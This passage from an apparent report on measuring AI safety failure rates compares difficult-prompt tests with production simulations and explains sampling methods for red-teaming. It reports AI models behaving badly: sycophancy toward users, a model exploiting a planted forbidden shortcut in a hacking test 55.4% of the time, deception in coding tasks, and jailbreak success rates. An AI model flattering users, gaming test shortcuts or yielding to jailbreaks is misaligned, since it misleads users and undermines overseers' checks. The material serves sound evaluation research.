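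A test on selected prompts can also get the size of a change about right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5's main chat model with GPT-4o on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The new model's sycophancy score was 64% lower on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. In a random sample of responses from early live trials, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had trained the new model specifically to be less sycophantic, and a change that large is easier to detect than most changes between later models.

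### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can't sample a developer's traffic, so OpenAI tested whether they could run the same simulation on public data. WildChat is a dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in use 63.9% of the time.

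An average factor of 2.44 is small compared with the ratios for difficult prompts, even though WildChat is old and its users were volunteers. Individual forecasts can still be far off. In a similar analysis with five models and 19 kinds of failure, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the rate in use. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. WildChat contains little of that kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

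Sheahan and Carroll also found some evidence that difficult tests and ordinary conversations can rank models in nearly the same order. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on which model was worse in 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

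Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the close agreement: models that behave well in ordinary conversation may also behave well under pressure, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures such as making things up. The judge came from OpenAI and may have been biased towards that company's models. The agreement is compatible with the poor record of the difficult prompts because Sheahan and Carroll compared overall scores for models from different companies and periods, which can differ greatly, while Williams and colleagues compared one kind of failure at a time in successive models from one company.

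### How different the prompts look

Red-teamers without access to failure rates in ordinary use can at least check whether their prompts resemble what users send. Kaur compared two widely used public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured how much the prompts' words overlapped and used a small language model to measure how close the prompts were in meaning.

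| Measure | Benchmark prompts with one another | Benchmark prompts with real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Meaning | 0.19 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur concludes that they cover a narrow range of possible prompts and don't represent ordinary traffic. She also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would not make a test much more like ordinary use.

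The similarity of red-team prompts to one another is weak evidence about failure rates, because recipe questions would probably also resemble each other more than they resemble general traffic. The bias depends on how often a system fails on the prompts that testers over-represent, and two prompts with very different wording may be equally likely to cause a failure. OpenAI's difficult prompts came from real conversations, yet their failure rates were still hundreds of times the rates in ordinary use.

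Kaur warns that her figures don't measure how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, so a benchmark could be very different from it and still closely match what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

### What developers say about their own rates

Developers now often state that their test results aren't failure rates in ordinary use, but they haven't always been clear about this. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks as "conversations representative of production data". It also said it had designed the set to be more challenging than its older one. A reader who noticed only the first description could easily have mistaken the reported failure rates for those in ordinary use.

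By July 2026, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI described the same benchmarks as representative of "challenging examples from production data". It said it had built them around cases where its existing models weren't yet responding ideally, and that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has similar warnings for many of its tests:

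| Test | How OpenAI selected the cases | What it says about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Difficult real conversations that existing models had not handled ideally | Not representative of average traffic |
| Users under 18 | Some of the most challenging examples derived from real use | Not an estimate of how often failures occur in typical use |
| Known jailbreaks | Prompts from automated attackers told to jailbreak GPT models, half of them from an attacker not used in training | Older models' scores don't represent real traffic |
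| Factual errors | Conversations that users had flagged as containing errors | Error rates probably much higher than in use |
| Deception in coding | Tasks chosen because they might elicit dishonesty | Not expected to match the rate in use |
| Simulated internal coding | More than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, replayed with the new model | A signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety elsewhere |

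The last two columns matter when judging how much a model has improved. In one especially hard test, OpenAI took the most difficult problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the simulation of internal coding, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both results favour Astra, but only the hard test could suggest that the problem had disappeared. OpenAI says the zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real settings.

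OpenAI has also started publishing forecasts of failure rates in ordinary use next to its results on difficult prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 responses in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But it had changed the simulation so much since the previous card that it couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. Published forecasts are much more useful if the developer keeps the method stable long enough to test them.

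The internal monitoring rate that Anthropic publishes for Mythos 5.1 can't be compared in the same way with the model's results on harmful requests, because the two cover different kinds of failure.

OpenAI and Anthropic were more explicit when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the test environments were deliberately difficult and that readers shouldn't take the results as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that its tests covered difficult or high-stakes situations "rather than ordinary use cases". Anthropic valued these tests because they were likely to catch behaviour that testing with real users might miss.

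One test in that exercise also shows how selection can affect a comparison between companies. Human red-teamers found prompts that made particular OpenAI models disobey their standing instructions, and OpenAI replayed the same prompts on Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said this was to be expected because the prompts targeted its own models and the Claude models might have other weaknesses the test didn't cover.

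### Rare and severe misuse

Many security researchers would object to judging the most dangerous failures by how often they occur in ordinary use. One response that helps somebody make a biological weapon matters more than thousands of rude ones, and a very low average rate is little reassurance if a determined attacker can get that response at will.

Random samples of traffic also tend to miss such failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, but a service that handled a billion would have about a hundred.

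Past traffic can also be misleading about attackers for other reasons. It reflects what people have tried so far, so if someone shares a working jailbreak, the failure rate in use can jump without any change to the model. People planning serious misuse may also refuse to share their data or use the API instead, and OpenAI's sample excludes both groups.

OpenAI largely accepts the objection and presents simulation as an addition to red-teaming. How much the objection matters depends on the harm. Discussing OpenAI's forecasts in *GPT-5.6*, thezvi doesn't much mind if people can jailbreak a model into making hateful statements, as long as hateful output is rare in practice. For such failures, the rate in ordinary use is more useful than the rate on difficult prompts, and OpenAI's figures for hate show that the two can differ widely.

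For severe misuse, the relevant failure rate is the rate under real attacks, not in ordinary traffic. A red-team rate may not match it, since real attackers may do better or worse than the testers. Nobody outside the developers can tell which without a collection of real attacks. Kaur therefore considers building such a collection a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could deliberately over-sample conversations that are likely to produce failures and then correct for the over-sampling. They add that this would still miss dangers from a new model's abilities if none of the old conversations call on those abilities.

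## How can adversarial prompts be drawn with known probabilities?

A tester who wants a probability sample of attacks needs a sampling frame and a random procedure for drawing from it. The frame can be a usage log, a public conversation dataset, a catalogue of goals and techniques, or a program that generates prompts. Each omits some of the attacks a system will receive.

### Where the prompts can come from

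A developer's own logs are the most direct sampling frame. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, suggest building test sets from past usage or from a small trial release. Attacks are rare in such data, though. If 1% of requests are adversarial, a random sample of 5,000 requests contains about 50 attacks. The developer could sample only from requests a classifier flags as attacks, but then any attack the classifier misses has no chance of entering the sample. Logs also don't show how people will attack the next model.

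Outsiders can draw prompts from public datasets such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The inclusion probabilities are just as easy to calculate, but these datasets mostly contain ordinary conversations with older models.

Prompts can be drawn from a catalogue that combines attack goals with techniques. Crossing 300 goals with the 27 techniques that Dziemian and colleagues identified, in ten languages, gives 81,000 combinations, and a computer can draw from these at random. Giving every combination the same chance is a choice to weight them equally, and real attackers surely favour some over others. Somebody also has to write a prompt for each combination drawn, so the wording still depends on the writer's judgement.

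The wording of a request can greatly change how often a model answers it harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark 25 times. None of the rewordings was meant as a jailbreak. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, would answer the original wording harmfully about once in 8 million tries, and the most harmful of the 25 rewordings 28% of the time. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but testers clearly can't learn much about a goal in general from a catalogue with only one wording of it. They can reduce the problem by collecting many wordings for each combination and drawing one at random.

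The last kind of frame is a generator, usually a language model that writes prompts from a fixed instruction. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. They had it write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It wrote each prompt independently, without seeing the results of earlier ones, so the prompts are a simple random sample of what that generator produces. Automated attackers that revise their prompts after each result don't produce such a sample.

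The probability of a generated prompt is the product of the probabilities the generator gave each successive word or word fragment. Testers need this probability only if they draw some prompts more often than the generator would and then correct for the difference.

A prompt generator leaves out prompts it is unlikely to write, and its refusals can exclude prompts on the most dangerous topics. Angell and colleagues used only 309 of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT because Grok-3 refused to reword four about biosecurity.

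### What simple random sampling costs

Once there is a sampling frame, the simplest design is to draw prompts from it with equal probability and count the failures. This requires many prompts when failures are rare.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 prompts with no failures.

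Kaur calculates the exact numbers and compares them with AdvBench, whose 520 prompts make it a fairly typical public benchmark:

| True failure rate | Clean prompts needed to rule it out | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Zero failures on 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. At best, it establishes an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. That bound applies only to the population from which the prompts were drawn, and AdvBench is not a random sample from any population.

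The 300,000 figure is also optimistic. A system that fails once in a million prompts has a tenth of the maximum failure rate allowed, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a test that size. A judge that wrongly flags 1 acceptable response in 10,000 would flag about 30 responses from a perfect system, so people would have to check every flag. Prompts that share a template also form clusters, which makes a test with no failures more likely at any given failure rate.

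Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur simulated a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% because, she says, a halving is the improvement safety reports most often claim. Across eight evaluation suites, power (the chance of detecting a real difference) ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench, so a developer that had made this improvement would fail to show it on AdvBench more than three times out of four.

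Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, whereas 299 prompts with no failures are enough to rule out a 1% rate for a single model. More suites are large enough when failures are common, and at a starting rate of 8%, half of them had enough prompts. These figures depend only on the size of each suite and on failure rates that Kaur assumed. XSTest's 250 prompts measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the percentages describe sample sizes and are not a ranking of the suites. Her calculation also treats the two models' prompts as separate samples. Testing both models on the same prompts would usually require fewer.

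### Drawing likely failures more often

A simple random sample consists mostly of prompts that don't fail. Testers can instead draw likely failures more often and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be a prompt's share of the target population and *q*(*x*) its chance of selection on each draw. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of the failure rate is

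estimate = average over the draws of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

A prompt drawn ten times as often as its share of the population counts a tenth as much. Over many repetitions the estimate averages Σ *q* × *h* × *p*/*q* = Σ *p* × *h*, which is the true rate. The *q* cancels, so the tester's guesses about which prompts will fail can be wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as every prompt that might fail has some chance of being drawn.

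In the earlier example, routine, sensitive and adversarial prompts made up 94%, 5% and 1% of use and failed 0.1%, 2% and 20% of the time, for a true rate of 0.394%. Suppose a computer draws 1,000 prompts, of which about 70% are routine, 20% sensitive and 10% adversarial. The weights *p*/*q* are 94/70 = 1.34, 5/20 = 0.25 and 1/10 = 0.1. If 1 routine, 4 sensitive and 20 adversarial prompts fail, the estimate is (1.34 + 1 + 2)/1,000 = 0.434%, close to the true rate.

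The choice of mix matters a great deal:

| Mix of draws (routine/sensitive/adversarial) | Weights | Failures expected in 1,000 draws | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94/5/1, simple random | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 70/20/10 | 1.34, 0.25, 0.1 | 25 | 0.13 |
| 10/30/60, the red team's mix | 9.4, 0.17, 0.017 | 126 | 0.30 |

With the 70/20/10 mix, 1,000 prompts give about as precise an estimate as 2,300 simple random ones. The red team's mix finds by far the most failures but gives the least precise estimate, even with exact correction for the known probabilities.

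The weight of 9.4 makes a single test unreliable, because one routine failure counts as much as 564 adversarial ones. About 90% of the time, the test finds no routine failures and the estimate is near 0.3%, about a quarter too low. Most of the rest of the time, it finds one and the estimate is about 1.2%, three times the true rate. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs the test once. The tester also can't tell from a low estimate that there is a problem, because the large weight appears in the calculation only when a routine prompt fails.

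Importance sampling can be unreliable at very low failure rates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models with one, two or four layers, using input distributions whose probabilities they could compute. They estimated the chance that a model would produce a particular word fragment when that chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the fragment, so it returned an estimate of zero. An estimator that returns zero in 999 of 1,000 runs and 1,000 times the true value in the other is unbiased, but each estimate is too inaccurate to rely on.

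Parulekar and Liu instead searched the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing its input. They broke the rare event into likelier steps. If each of six steps has a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, the whole event has a 1 in a million chance. A tester can estimate the chance of each step from a modest sample. This method usually did better than the best earlier one when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method sometimes did better because it tended to overestimate. They suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

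### Tests on classifiers

Researchers have compared many of these designs on classifiers, which assign inputs to categories and so have answers that are easy to check. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared 13 strategies for choosing inputs, using 17 models that classify computer code. The models detected duplicated code, security vulnerabilities and "technical debt" (shortcuts that will make the code harder to maintain). The researchers already had the right answer for every input, so they knew each model's true accuracy. They then used each strategy to choose 200 inputs, as if they could check only that many, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

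Twelve of the strategies used a risk score to guess which inputs the model would get wrong. The researchers tried seven such scores. The table gives results for five strategies, with the model's own confidence as the score wherever the strategy needs one:

| Strategy | Error, duplicates (points) | Error, debt | Error, vulnerabilities | Failures found, duplicates | Failures found, debt | Failures found, vulnerabilities |
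|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 41 | 80 | 77 |
| KCenterHT | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 42 | 80 | 76 |
| SUPS | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 44 | 89 | 83 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 76 | 102 | 95 |
| RHC-S | 9.1 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 83 | 102 | 92 |

KCenterHT divides the inputs into groups that cover the whole range of risk scores and samples at random within each. It gave some of the best accuracy estimates but found no more failures than simple random sampling. DeepEST and RHC-S, which concentrate on risky inputs, found up to twice as many failures as simple random sampling, but their accuracy estimates were two to four times worse. SUPS draws inputs in proportion to their risk score and applies the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. It found slightly more failures than simple random sampling, and its estimates were about as accurate, a much smaller gain than the theory allows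 with a good risk score.

A strategy called PPSsys draws risky inputs more often and never draws the same one twice. It uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each failure by the inverse of its inclusion probability and divides the total by the population size. On duplicated code, its error was 1.9 points with one risk score and 34.9 with another, probably because some weights were very large. Asgari and colleagues also tried the same draws with the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead, so the estimated rate can never exceed 100%. This cut the 34.9-point error to 6.3 points, but raised the error from 4.8 to 6.8 points when model confidence was the risk score.

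Asgari and colleagues studied classifiers and left out models that generate text, such as chat systems, because failure is harder to define for them and most of the risk scores have no direct equivalent. The classifiers also failed on roughly 20% to 40% of inputs, and oversampling failures helps less when they are this common.

Gains tend to be larger when errors are rare, judging by Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026). They combined importance sampling with stratification by dividing the inputs into groups, matching each group's share of the sample to its share of the population, and favouring risky inputs only within groups. Chance then can't leave any group over-represented, and the weights have to correct only for choices made within groups.

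On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the model misread 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen by the combined method were worth about 900 random ones. Importance sampling alone made them worth about 780, and stratification alone gave no benefit. On credit-card defaults, where the model was wrong 19% of the time, each label chosen by the combined method was worth only 1.4 random ones. The combined method also helped when the risk score was poor. On a small breast-cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

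With 80 labels on another set of digits, the combination was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats ordinary stratified sampling only if the risk score reduces the variance within groups on average. Applying the method to a chat system would require a score that predicts harmful responses, which their experiments didn't include.

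### Rare responses to a single prompt

A chat system can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has its own failure probability. Sampling responses is easier to control than sampling prompts, because anyone with the model's weights can compute the exact probability of any response.

Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models StrongREJECT's 313 requests, with no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

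To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could mix the two models or let the unsafe version write only the start of an answer. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But brute force with 10,000 samples can't confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so estimates such as 1 in 8 million have no independent check.

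In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a method that does not need an unsafe version of the model. They note that measuring a probability of about 1 in 100,000 by plain sampling may take on the order of a million responses. This is more than the 300,000 needed to bound it, because an accurate estimate requires several observed failures. Their method starts many responses at once and pauses at intervals to judge which are likely to fail. Suppose that there are ten unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.1, and one looks likely to fail. The method might replace that one with five copies weighing 0.02 each, and reduce the other nine to five weighing 0.18 each. The total weight is still 1, but half of the responses now continue from the one that looked likely to fail. The final estimate is the combined weight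 of the responses that fail. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however badly the method judges which responses are likely to fail, although bad judgements make it less precise. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general set of tools for the same problem.

All these methods start from a given prompt, so to get a failure rate for a population of prompts, a tester still has to draw the prompts from a sampling frame. Angell and colleagues think that modeling the prompts ordinary users send and estimating failure rates on those would be an extremely valuable next step.

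### Extrapolating from a small test

Another way to save trials is to extrapolate from a small test. Attackers can repeat an attack thousands of times, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict best-of-1,000 rates from 100 attempts per goal.

The obvious approach is to take each goal's observed success rate and apply the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. But a goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as impossible, when its real success rate might be 1 in 500. Feng and colleagues assume instead that success rates across goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that attempts at a given goal are independent. For large numbers of attempts this implies

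share of goals unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^*α*,

where *α* comes from fitting the Beta distribution to the number of successes per goal. If 40% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, about 16% should still be unbroken after 1,000.

In tests on 159 HarmBench goals, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges, the formula's predictions missed the real best-of-1,000 rates by an average of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the obvious approach. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% for a real rate of 88.6%. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals in the prompt had a lower success rate than a trained attack model after one attempt, but a higher one by the 15th.

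Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted curve describes only the chosen goals, attack, target and judge. Using a Beta distribution also assumes that every goal has some chance of success, so the predicted rate always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. That prediction may be badly wrong for a system that blocks some requests completely, and a test that stops at 1,000 attempts might not reveal the error.

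Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts. They want to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be among, say, 90,000 that users might send, after testing 1,000 or fewer. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw prompts independently from the generator.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and transform each one to −log(−log *p*).
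4. Fit a straight line between these values and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are in the sample, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, which predicts it for many kinds of distribution. The method can forecast a failure that the test never produced because it uses prompts that almost cause a failure, which a plain count of failures ignores.

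In the main experiments, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 for a simpler method. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. To save time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

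An error of a factor of 50 is large, but it may be tolerable when the alternative is a test with no failures that can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a billion. The forecasts are sensitive to which ten prompts happen to rank highest. They also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while popular systems receive billions of requests. Both kinds of extrapolation need far fewer trials than the 3/*n* bound because they assume a particular shape for the untested part of the distribution, while the bound needs no assumption about untested prompts.

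### Attacks that no frame contains

The main objection is that attackers adapt. They see how a system responds and change their approach, and no sampling frame can include an attack that nobody has invented. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may.

The objection is correct that such a test can't limit the failure rate for attacks from outside its sampling frame. Suppose a developer shows that prompts from the frame cause failures less than once in 100,000 tries. If 1% of real attacks use a technique from outside the frame that works 30% of the time, the overall failure rate among attacks is at least 0.3%, or 300 times the bound.

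A claim about a stated frame is still useful because another laboratory can check it. If the claim is that "prompts from this generator, with these settings, fail less than once in 100,000 times", the second laboratory can draw its own prompts and measure the rate. If that rate is clearly different, the model, the judge or the procedure has changed. Two teams of testers who choose prompts freely may get different rates just because they tried different things. The developer can also draw fresh prompts for each new version of a model, which makes it harder to improve the score by training on the test.

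When the frame is stated, people can also see what it omits. If someone discovers a new technique, testers can add it to the catalogue, draw a new sample and measure how much the failure rate rises. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts continuously on live traffic, so that the frame keeps up with what users send. New attacks would then go uncounted for less time, but they still couldn't appear in the data until people started using them.

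## What do strata fix that quotas do not?

A red-team plan that asks for 50 prompts in each category of harm and leaves the wording to the testers is a quota design, like the ones pollsters used in 1948. To turn it into a stratified sample, the organisers would have to draw the prompts at random within each category and know each category's share of the target population.

Researchers sometimes call a quota design stratified. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes 320 attacks on Gemini and GPT-4 as stratified by four kinds of attack, with equal numbers of each. A language model wrote every attack, and in half of the trials that model was also the target. The equal numbers don't show how likely any particular prompt was to appear.

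Benchmarks use category quotas too. For *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons commissioned new prompts from suppliers. The practice set and the confidential official set each contain 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each hazard category. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so a model that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it. But the random draw makes the sets representative only of what the suppliers wrote.

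Equal quotas can suit a study's purpose. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models word their refusals across 14 kinds of harm. It uses ten prompts for each kind, plus 60 from real conversations, capped so that common kinds of harm don't dominate. The 16 models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. That rate applies to these 200 prompts, and there is no reason to expect real harmful requests to succeed equally often.

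### The estimate and its error

In a stratified sample, the tester multiplies each group's observed failure rate by the group's share of the target population and adds the results:

estimate = Σ *W*ₕ *f*ₕ

Here *W*ₕ is group *h*'s share of the population, and *f*ₕ is the fraction of its sampled prompts that fail. Because prompts are drawn at random within each group, *f*ₕ equals the group's true failure rate *p*ₕ on average, so the whole estimate is unbiased. Neyman showed that this holds for any population, as long as the sample includes at least one member of every group.

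If the tester draws *n*ₕ prompts from group *h*, and each group is much larger than its sample, then

variance = Σ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

and the standard error is the square root of the variance. Differences between groups don't appear in the formula, because the design fixes how many prompts come from each. In a simple random sample they add to the error, since chance may supply too many adversarial prompts or too few. Sampling each group in proportion to its share therefore beats simple random sampling whenever the groups' failure rates differ, a textbook result that *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) sets out.

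Neyman found that a tester can often do better than proportional sampling. One more prompt from group *h* lowers the variance by about *W*ₕ²*σ*ₕ²/*n*ₕ², where *σ*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) is the standard deviation of results within the group. The best allocation makes this gain equal in every group, which happens when

*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ / Σ *W*ₖ*σ*ₖ.

The number of samples from each group should be proportional to the group's share times its standard deviation. If the tester doesn't know the standard deviations and treats them as equal, this rule reduces to proportional sampling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both allocations from the same minimisation. It gets proportional sampling by using an error bound that holds however much results vary within groups.

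In the earlier three-group example, routine, sensitive and adversarial prompts made up 94%, 5% and 1% of use and failed 0.1%, 2% and 20% of the time. The values of *W*ₕ*σ*ₕ are 0.0297, 0.0070 and 0.0040. With 1,500 prompts, the possible designs compare as follows:

| Design | Routine | Sensitive | Adversarial | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 1,410 | about 75 | about 15 | 0.16 |
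| Proportional | 1,410 | 75 | 15 | 0.153 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.138 |
| Neyman's rule | 1,095 | 258 | 147 | 0.105 |
| Red team's mix | 150 | 450 | 900 | 0.245 |

All five designs assume random selection within groups. With Neyman's rule, 1,500 prompts give as precise an estimate as about 3,550 chosen by simple random sampling. Proportional sampling barely helps, because most of the variation in this example lies within the groups. The red team's mix again gives the least precise estimate, and about 98% of that estimate's variance comes from the 150 routine prompts.

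### Choosing the allocation without knowing the answer

Using Neyman's rule to set sample sizes requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to find. Neyman suggested estimating the standard deviations with a preliminary enquiry, and the Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw adjusted its sample sizes this way for a survey of Polish workers. Where that was impossible, he recommended proportional sampling, because a wrong adjustment can be worse than none. The red team's mix of prompts is a wrong adjustment of this kind.

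He also warned against dropping groups that look unpromising. In some Polish districts only about 5% of people were workers, against 60% in others, but the districts with few workers might together contain as many workers as the others, living in very different family conditions. A red team that skips routine prompts because they rarely cause failures similarly risks missing a large share of the total. In the example, routine prompts cause almost a quarter of all failures.

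Newer methods estimate the standard deviations during the test. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes one that keeps a range of plausible variances for each group. At every step, it draws one value from each range and takes the next observation from the group where it would most reduce the estimated error.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller model to divide questions into strata. The smaller model answers each question ten times, and they sort the questions into five strata by how much the answers differ in meaning. They then sample more heavily from strata where the smaller model is less consistent. If the smaller model is a poor guide to the larger one, the estimate loses precision but remains unbiased for the pool of questions. On average, their method needed 22.9% fewer expert labels than uniform sampling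 for the same precision.

Liu and colleagues add a constant to each group's estimated standard deviation, so no group's sampling rate can exceed another's by more than about two-thirds. This limits both the harm from a bad estimate and the possible gain. They tested the method on questions with checkable answers, such as science problems. Harmful responses are usually much rarer than wrong answers to hard questions, so the saving in a safety test could be quite different.

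Rare failures also make the standard error hard to estimate. If the true failure rate on routine prompts is 0.1%, a sample of 1,095 has a one-in-three chance of containing no failures. Putting the observed rates into the variance formula would then give zero error for 94% of use. The rule of three reflects the uncertainty better. Under it, a sample of 1,095 with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.27%, which would contribute 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate.

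The developer may also need something other than a precise average. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer who labels results one at a time until there is enough evidence to decide on an update. Under Neyman's rule, the developer may rarely label the prompts that most limit how fast this evidence builds up. In one example, the developer would label one prompt about a sixth as often as another. A developer worried about a few very damaging failures may reasonably draw more prompts from the areas where they occur than the rule recommends.

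### The bias that quotas leave

Suppose a red team adopts Neyman's numbers, 1,095, 258 and 147, but the testers write the prompts. Let *q*ₕ be the failure rate on the kind of prompt they tend to write for group *h*. Even with perfectly known shares, the weighted estimate then has

bias = Σ *W*ₕ(*q*ₕ − *p*ₕ).

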